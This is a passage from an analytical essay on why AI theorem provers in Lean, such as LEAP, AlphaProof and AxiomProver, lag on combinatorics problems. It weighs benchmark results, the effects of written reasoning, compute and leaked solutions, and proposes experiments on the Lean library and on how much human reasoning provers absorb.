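With written reasoning, the large model solved only three more CombiBench problems and the smaller model only two more. Even if the large model's two modes disagreed on just three problems, all three would favour reasoning by chance one time in eight.

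There is also no sign that reasoning helps most in combinatorics. Writing out the reasoning raised the large model's score by a third on CombiBench but more than doubled it on PutnamBench, which contains few combinatorics problems. If provers mainly lacked ideas in combinatorics, and reasoning supplied them, we would expect the larger gain on CombiBench.

Written reasoning also uses more compute. On miniF2F, the large model produced about nine times as much text with reasoning as without it, and the small model about ten times as much. The reasoning mode had received additional reinforcement learning too.

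Compute alone can't explain the large model's gain on PutnamBench, though. The model solved 22 problems with reasoning in 32 attempts each, but only 16 without reasoning in 1,024 attempts each. If proofs on the two benchmarks are similar in length, it generated more than three times as much text in total without reasoning. The same test on CombiBench would show whether this is also true of combinatorics.

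### One model, four methods

The results in *LEAP* make it possible to hold the language model fixed and vary the method around it. In each row of this table, Gemini 3.1 Pro works on the same Lean-IMO-Bench problems. It has 128 attempts per problem when it writes whole proofs, and the other methods have two:

| Method | Basic: algebra | Basic: number theory | Basic: combinatorics | Advanced: algebra | Advanced: number theory | Advanced: combinatorics |
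|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, no feedback from Lean | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 8 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 8 |
| LEAP without its shared lemma store | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 8 |
| LEAP | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 8 |

On the Basic half, better methods increased the number of combinatorics problems solved from one to all eight. At this level, a model that can already reason in prose evidently needs help with planning, feedback and reusing lemmas. On the Advanced half, the same improvements increased the number of algebra problems solved from zero to eight, but combinatorics only from one to two. More attempts at planning and formalizing don't seem to resolve the main difficulty of the hard combinatorics problems.

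The table shows that a prover can work informally and still have a large gap on hard problems. It doesn't compare proving with and without ordinary language, because Gemini 3.1 Pro can reason in prose in every row.

Changing the model can matter as much as changing the method. Numina-Lean-Agent solved four of the eight Basic combinatorics problems when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. It solved all eight with Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model and Gemini as a discussion partner. On the Advanced half, its score rose from four to seven in algebra, but only from one to two in combinatorics.

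### When the prover receives the proof

The clearest test of the insight view is to give a prover a complete solution in ordinary language. If the missing idea was the obstacle, most of the gap should then close.

*LEAP* reports a test of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro received correct prose proofs for the Lean-IMO-Bench problems and had 128 attempts to translate each one. It solved six of the 30 Basic problems and one of the 30 Advanced ones, the same as without the proofs, although successful attempts on the Advanced problems rose from about 8 to about 31 out of 3,840.

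*LEAP* concludes that writing valid Lean is the bottleneck, since the model can already solve these problems in natural language. That conclusion is too strong for the Advanced half, because the natural-language scores the paper cites come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored only 17.6% there. The translator also had to write each Lean proof in one attempt, without error messages. A model that can't write a thousand correct lines at the first attempt will fail even when given the solution, whatever the subject. The results aren't broken down by subject, so they can't show whether combinatorial proofs are harder to translate.

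A prover can do much more with a prose proof when it gets feedback from Lean. Donald Knuth posed a problem about a three-dimensional grid with m points in each direction. Arrows run from each point to the next one in each direction, wrapping around at the edges. The task is to divide the arrows into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once.

For even m, LEAP received a human proof and formalized a key part of it showing that a flattened version of one route forms a single cycle. This part takes about 20 pages in prose and over 5,000 lines in LEAP's Lean proof. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), a paper on research combinatorics, also reports extensive use of Aristotle to fill gaps in Lean proofs and formalize informal arguments.

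These successes show that long combinatorial proofs can be formalized once someone has found them, but not how often such attempts fail or whether algebra would have been easier. A small experiment could help explain the olympiad gap by giving LEAP official solutions to the six hard combinatorics problems it missed in Lean-IMO-Bench. If it then proved most of them, it had probably lacked the idea. If it still failed, that would count against the insight view.

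### Better models, more compute and leaked solutions

Provers that reason informally are usually newer than those that search directly in Lean, which can make their method look better than it is. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, whereas LEAP solved all nine without reference proofs or web search. But LEAP differs from AlphaProof both in its method and in using a much newer and more capable language model.

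The compute a single system uses also varies from problem to problem. LEAP used about 361,000 tokens, or pieces of text, on Problem A3 of the 2025 Putnam exam and about 10 million on A5. If LEAP had stopped after a million tokens, it would have missed A5, and the failure might have looked like a lack of insight.

Leaked solutions are particularly hard to rule out. CombiBench contains both combinatorics problems from the 2024 IMO, and complete Lean proofs of both were already in Mathlib's archive when Liu and colleagues published the benchmark. Ordinary-language solutions to older IMO problems are also easy to find. An informal-first prover can use these more directly than AlphaProof could, by recalling the prose and translating it. An observer cannot tell whether the prover did this or came up with the idea itself.

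Errors in CombiBench add to the uncertainty. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports "significant formalization issues" in the benchmark and gives its own CombiBench score only for reference. Models are less likely to have seen the problems in new contests such as the 2025 Putnam exam, if their training ended before the contest and the prover can't search the web, but these contests contain too few combinatorics problems to measure a gap.

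### An experiment on the library

Adding theorems or definitions to the library could show whether the library matters, but the additions can easily give away the solution. LEAP's shared store avoids this because the system writes its own lemmas. The store helped with medium combinatorics problems but not with hard ones. However, it can't contain a lemma that LEAP did not generate.

Several projects could support a cleaner test. *LAMP* (2026) introduces a Lean library for combinatorics on words, the study of sequences of letters, where provers previously had to build definitions and lemmas from scratch. One could run the same prover with and without the library. *TaoBench* (2026) tests whether provers can work beyond Mathlib by stating theorems with a textbook's own definitions. Comparing a prover's results on these theorems with its results on equivalent statements in Mathlib's terms would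 show how much familiar definitions help.

*VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark for proofs about software, has a mode that gives the prover the relevant definitions and the statements of helpful lemmas. For an olympiad problem, this would give too much help if somebody had chosen the lemmas by looking at a known solution, because the list would reveal much of the plan.

One could measure how much earlier lemmas help a prover by adapting a test from *Numina Fuse* (2026), which presents a tool for interactive formalization. The researchers took 52 lemmas from existing Lean developments. For each one, the prover received a file with everything that came before it, already proved, and had one attempt of at most 30 minutes. A separate program checked that the result proved the right statement and used only three standard axioms. One could repeat this test but give the prover only the definitions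 that the target statement needs.

For olympiad problems, the experiment might work as follows:

1. Choose 40 combinatorics problems and 40 from algebra and number theory on which students had similar scores.
2. Before the problems are known to them, have Lean experts prepare a file for each subject. The combinatorics file could define boards, paths, colourings and strategies. It could also prove general facts, for example that a path from the first row to the last visits every row in between, or that a process must stop if each step lowers some whole number.
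3. Run the same prover on every problem with Mathlib alone and with the prepared file, using the same limits on time and text. A third run with an equally long but irrelevant file would show whether the extra text itself makes a difference.
4. Repeat all the runs with an ordinary-language solution supplied.

The file for combinatorics could include Myers's general lemmas about paths from his proof for Turbo the snail, but not the staircase, since that is the solution's main idea. The fourth step separates missing tools from missing ideas:

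| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The prepared files close most of the gap by themselves | The library lacks useful definitions and lemmas |
| The ordinary-language solutions close most of it by themselves | Provers have trouble finding the ideas |
| Neither helps much alone, but together they close it | Both obstacles matter |
| The gap remains with both | Writing the formal proof is harder in combinatorics for reasons that the prepared file doesn't address |

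The test uses forty problems per group because eight would be too few. Even if the prepared file made no real difference, chance could easily move two problems in its favour. Six problems all moving the same way would be much more convincing, since the chance of six coin tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 64.

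## What each explanation implies about the human knowledge in provers

AlphaProof started from a great deal of human material, and some of that material stayed in use throughout, though descriptions of the system tend to stress how much it learned alone. Google DeepMind wrote that it trains itself, and Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported that it learns by trial and error "without human intervention". These accounts fairly describe its reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof had to find its own proofs.

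### What people gave AlphaProof

| Material | Amount | What it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Text and computer code | 300 billion tokens | Mathematical vocabulary, well-known methods, perhaps solutions to old contest problems |
| Proof steps from Mathlib | 300,000 | Habits, such as which tactic people use in a given proof state |
| Problems in ordinary language | About 1 million, which became about 80 million Lean statements | A sense of what people consider worth asking |
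| Gemini's candidate answers and problem variants | Hundreds of answers and hundreds of thousands of variants for a hard problem | Likely answers, and related problems to practise on |
| Experts' Lean statements | One for each 2024 IMO problem outside geometry | A ready-made mathematical model of the situation |

The token and proof-step counts come from Hubert and colleagues, the figure of a million problems from Google DeepMind, and the figure of 80 million Lean statements from Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the journal article. The problems range from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Since each problem became about eighty Lean statements on average, the training set was less varied than its size suggests.

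Hubert and colleagues don't list the documents in the 300 billion tokens, so outsiders can't tell how many olympiad solutions they include. If every example had the maximum length, the training run would have gone through the whole collection about forty times. AlphaProof may therefore have memorized some prose solutions before it tried to prove anything in Lean.

The 300,000 Mathlib steps had more influence than their number suggests. Each one pairs a proof state with the tactic that a human author used there. AlphaProof first trained on them for about seven passes. During the main reinforcement learning, they made up a tenth of its training data, and its own proofs made up the rest. If a tenth of every batch was human steps, the network trained on each one more than 1,300 times on average.

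Human knowledge came less directly through Gemini. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread that Wieser started in 2025, a reader quotes a passage about how Gemini looked for candidate answers for the 2024 IMO. It could run Python code during the search, and its instructions included human-written examples.

In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt this kind of system from public materials, using 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, 258,000 Mathlib steps and about 97,000 translated problems. They explain that a prover needs human examples at the start because it is difficult to produce valid and varied tactics. If every tactic fails, the prover has no successes to learn from. NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. But Kripner and Straka lacked the resources to retrain it with each input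 removed in turn, so their results don't show which input matters most.

### A human trick and an odd habit

One of AlphaProof's published proofs shows how hard it is to trace an idea back to these inputs. A problem from the 2016 Putnam exam gives a function f with

$$f(x)+f\left(1-\frac1x\right)=\arctan x$$

for every x except 0, and asks for the integral of f from 0 to 1. The standard trick is to replace x by 1 − 1/x over and over. After three replacements one is back at x, so there are three equations for three unknown values of f. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives

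$$f(x)=\frac12\left(\arctan x-\arctan\left(1-\frac1x\right)+\arctan\frac1{1-x}\right).$$

AlphaProof's proof puts this expression under the integral almost immediately, as a person would. Some lines later it splits into two cases, one where real numbers exist and one where none do. It also names a variable `and`.

The trick could have come from a solution in the training text, from practice on similar equations, or from the search itself. The strange case distinction probably came from the search, which keeps any harmless step on the way to a proof. One can't tell from the finished proof whether AlphaProof reasoned like a person when it found the formula.

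### Turning a situation into mathematics

If formalization is the obstacle, provers lack the skill of turning a described situation into mathematics, which people use without noticing. AlphaProof's training would have taught it little of this skill, because during reinforcement learning it worked on Lean code in which Gemini had already turned every board or queue into sets and functions. It could learn to work with these mathematical models but had little practice in making them.

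Even when experts write the statement, a prover may need the skill to define a path or a state inside a proof.

People don't find all of the job easy either. According to the blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, Google DeepMind's team apparently needed more than a day to state the problem about Turbo the snail in Lean. The post also relays Timothy Gowers's remark that people find strategies natural to think about but not particularly easy to formalize. Anyone who has played a board game understands what a strategy is, but writing one as a Lean function is a separate skill that most mathematicians don't have.

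Pu and colleagues similarly distinguish understanding a problem from knowing Mathlib's definitions and conventions. When they produced training data, their program looked up relevant definitions before translating each problem, so the model didn't have to remember them. The resulting translator, MathForm-8B, still often got the meaning of CombiBench's problems wrong, which suggests that it has trouble understanding the situations they describe. But it is a small model, and Gemini and Claude may not have the same trouble.

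### Knowing what Mathlib's authors wrote down

If gaps in Mathlib are the obstacle, the human knowledge in a prover is roughly what people have written into Mathlib, and the prover is weak in the subjects they left out. Two results suggest, for opposite reasons, that this account is too simple.

Having the right facts isn't enough to produce a proof. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes LeanHammer, a tool that picks relevant theorems from the library and passes them to automatic procedures. In one test, the researchers gave it exactly the theorems that the human proof had used. Even then, almost every theorem it could prove had a human proof of only one or two lines. LeanHammer is a much simpler system than AlphaProof, so the test shows only how much the right facts help a system that has little else to work with.

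Provers can also use mathematics that they don't take from the library. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) reports that AxiomProver proved a new theorem in number theory after receiving only its statement in ordinary language. More than 1,000 of the Lean file's approximately 3,500 lines prove the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a nineteenth-century result about the denominators of the Bernoulli numbers. Presumably AxiomProver proved it because it had no suitable version to cite.

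This inference is easier to defend as a claim about fluency. A prover trained on thousands of Mathlib proofs about divisibility and almost none about games may encode as much knowledge of one as of the other, but work much faster on divisibility.

### Results without the thinking behind them

If insight is the obstacle, provers have learned people's proofs but not how people found them. This fits the Mathlib data well. People write Mathlib proofs to be compact and easy to maintain, and Kripner and Straka had to unfold them into small steps before a search-based prover could learn from them. Unfolding restores the steps of the finished proof but not the examples and wrong turns that came before it. Such a file has no record of anything like Newman's mistaken guess that 1 always ends up as the most common number, or his reasons for giving it up.

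On this view, informal-first provers do better because their language models were trained on lecture notes, forum threads and textbooks that explain why an approach is worth trying. Recent systems rely more on such models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* quotes the system's developers on a shift from specially trained provers to general language models that work in simple loops with Lean's error messages.

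Human text may not explain LEAP's success with medium combinatorics problems. Most published prose solutions also leave out the false starts, so even a million of them may contain little about how people found them. Developers also train language models by rewarding correct answers, which can produce ways of reasoning that nobody wrote down. LEAP's success could come from human reasoning learned from text, from this reward-based training, or simply from being able to plan in sentences instead of tactics.

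LEAP's failures on hard problems are just as ambiguous. These problems might require a kind of thinking that people rarely write down, or more of what LEAP already does.

If combinatorics problems are simply harder for everyone, we can infer little from the gap about the human knowledge in provers. A prover, like a student, can fail a hard problem without having learned the subject badly. If this explanation is right, problems that are harder for people should generally be harder for machines too.

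### Two problems from one contest

The 2024 IMO gives a good example of a failure that didn't come from missing knowledge. Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. Only a = b = 1 works, and the key is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1:

1. Neither a nor b shares a factor with ab + 1. By a theorem of Euler's, there is therefore a number L such that aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1 whenever n is a multiple of L.
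2. Take n to be one less than a multiple of L. Then a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab leaves the same remainder as 1 − 1 = 0, so ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b. In the same way, it divides bⁿ + a.
3. The greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, so ab + 1 must divide both numbers for *every* large n.
4. Now take n to be a large multiple of L. The two numbers leave the same remainders as 1 + b and 1 + a, so ab + 1 divides both of these. That is possible only if a and b are both 1.

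The writer of *alphaproof and the imo* gave this problem to two language models, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither solved it in about a dozen attempts. The writer then suggested working with remainders on division by ab + 1 and applying Euler's theorem. With that hint, o4-mini-high produced a valid proof in prose. The model evidently had the mathematics it needed but hadn't thought to use ab + 1. (Gemini didn't take up the hint.)

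On Problem 2, AlphaProof found ab + 1 without a hint, and its proof closely follows one of the official solutions. But its proof of Problem 6, about functions on the rational numbers, looks like no human solution the writer had seen. People usually begin by proving general properties of the function, for example that it never takes the same value twice. As far as the writer could tell, AlphaProof proved nothing general about the function and instead worked through a very long list of cases. The two proofs give conflicting evidence about whether AlphaProof reasons like a person.

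The wording of a problem can also affect whether a prover solves it. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a theorem in several equivalent forms and favours those worded most familiarly for the model. The rewriting can be as simple as turning a + b into b + a, and it improved the provers' results. Lean statements about games and boards often use definitions that appear nowhere else, so a prover might fail on such a statement even if it could prove the same fact in a more familiar form.

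### What is hard for people and for machines

After the 2025 Putnam exam, Axiom's staff concluded that different things are hard for people and for machines, and that nobody has a good theory of what makes a problem hard for a prover. Two problems outside combinatorics illustrate the difference.

In Problem A2, part of the solution is to show that

$$\cos x\le 1-\frac{4x^2}{\pi^2}$$

for x between 0 and π/2. A graph makes this obvious at a glance, but it was the heaviest part of AxiomProver's Lean proof.

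Problem A6 defeated almost everyone at Axiom. It defines a sequence by b₀ = 0 and bₙ₊₁ = 2bₙ² + bₙ + 1, which begins 0, 1, 4, 37, 2776. For every k ≥ 1, one must show that

$$b_{2^{k+1}}-2b_{2^k}$$

is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺² but not by 2²ᵏ⁺³. For k = 1 this is 2776 − 8 = 2768, which is 16 × 173. One of the mathematicians recognized the area of number theory that the problem belongs to and had the right idea, but couldn't carry it through. AxiomProver did, with a clumsy treatment of power series that the staff say no human would write.

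A prover can therefore do a calculation in which a person with the right idea could get lost, yet spend most of its effort on something a person sees immediately. But a few examples from one exam don't show how often what is hard for people differs from what is hard for provers.

*alphaproof and the imo* compares Problems 2 and 6, which AlphaProof solved, with Problems 5 and 3, which contestants found about as hard and AlphaProof missed. The writer judged that the missed problems required more creativity, while the solved ones mostly required persistence once a solver had found the right starting point. The missed problems were also the contest's combinatorics problems, so a comparison of only four problems can't show whether AlphaProof failed because they required creativity or because games and sequences are hard to work with in Lean.

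In a much larger collection, the problems that a prover missed also seem to take people more work. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes about 104,000 contest problems in Lean. Kimina-Prover proved 25% of them during its training, people proved another 11% on which it had failed, and the remaining 64% have no proof. The human proofs average 155 lines, compared with 98 for Kimina-Prover's, but people may simply write longer Lean proofs. A model translated about four fifths of the statements into Lean, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

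LeanHammer's results show the same tendency, since almost all the theorems it proved had very short human proofs. But length is a rough measure of difficulty, because Mathlib's contributors compress their proofs and a single line can contain an idea that took someone a week to find. Students' scores on the same problems would be a better measure, especially if researchers compared them with a prover's success rate subject by subject.

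### An experiment on borrowed thinking

The same text usually contains both knowledge of mathematics and knowledge of how people think. To separate their effects, researchers would have to change one and keep the other fixed. NanoProof makes this experiment practical because Kripner and Straka released its data and code, and its reinforcement learning took only 45 hours on eight graphics processors.

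An experimenter could train three copies from scratch on different texts about the same theorems:

| Copy | Training text |
|---|---|
| A | Polished human proofs |
| B | The same proofs, with people's accounts of the small cases they tried, their wrong guesses and the approaches they dropped |
| C | Proofs that a program found by search, written as plain symbolic steps |

All three copies would get the same amount of text, the same Mathlib steps and the same Lean problems for practice. The test would use new, fairly easy problems about dominoes, counters and simple games, since NanoProof can't solve IMO problems. Each copy would also have to prove the individual facts that a solution needs. If a copy could prove those facts but not solve the problem, missing mathematics wouldn't be the reason for the failure.

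The experimenter should also record the false claims that each copy tries to prove and compare them with the wrong guesses of students who attempt the same problems. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared proofs, because two solvers may find the same proof only because it is the one short proof, whereas there are many ways to be wrong. Copy C is needed because some wrong guesses are natural for any solver. For example, anyone who starts Newman's list with a single 1 might conclude that 1 will always be the most common number.

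| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| B solves more than A, and its mistakes are more like the students' | B has learned something about how people think |
| B solves more than A, but its mistakes are no more like the students' | The extra examples helped, but not by passing on human habits |
| A and B do equally well, and both beat C | Finished human proofs already contain most of what helps |
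| All three do equally well | Practice in Lean matters more than the source of the text |

One could also train a probe, a simple predictor that recovers some quantity from a network's internal activity. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains the method. In a domino problem whose statement doesn't mention colours, the quantity could be the difference between the numbers of black and white squares when the board is coloured. If a probe could recover this difference from copy B but not from copy A before either had written down a colouring, B would probably have learned to look for one.

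A network can contain information that doesn't help it find proofs, though. *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough* (2026) describes networks that learned to predict how a tactic changes a Lean proof state. One of them picked the true next state from among 64 states from other theorems 78% of the time. But a search that used the trained networks to choose which states to explore first proved fewer theorems than one that used an untrained network. The experimenter would therefore also have to alter the part of copy B's activity that carries the colour difference, and check whether B stops proposing colourings.
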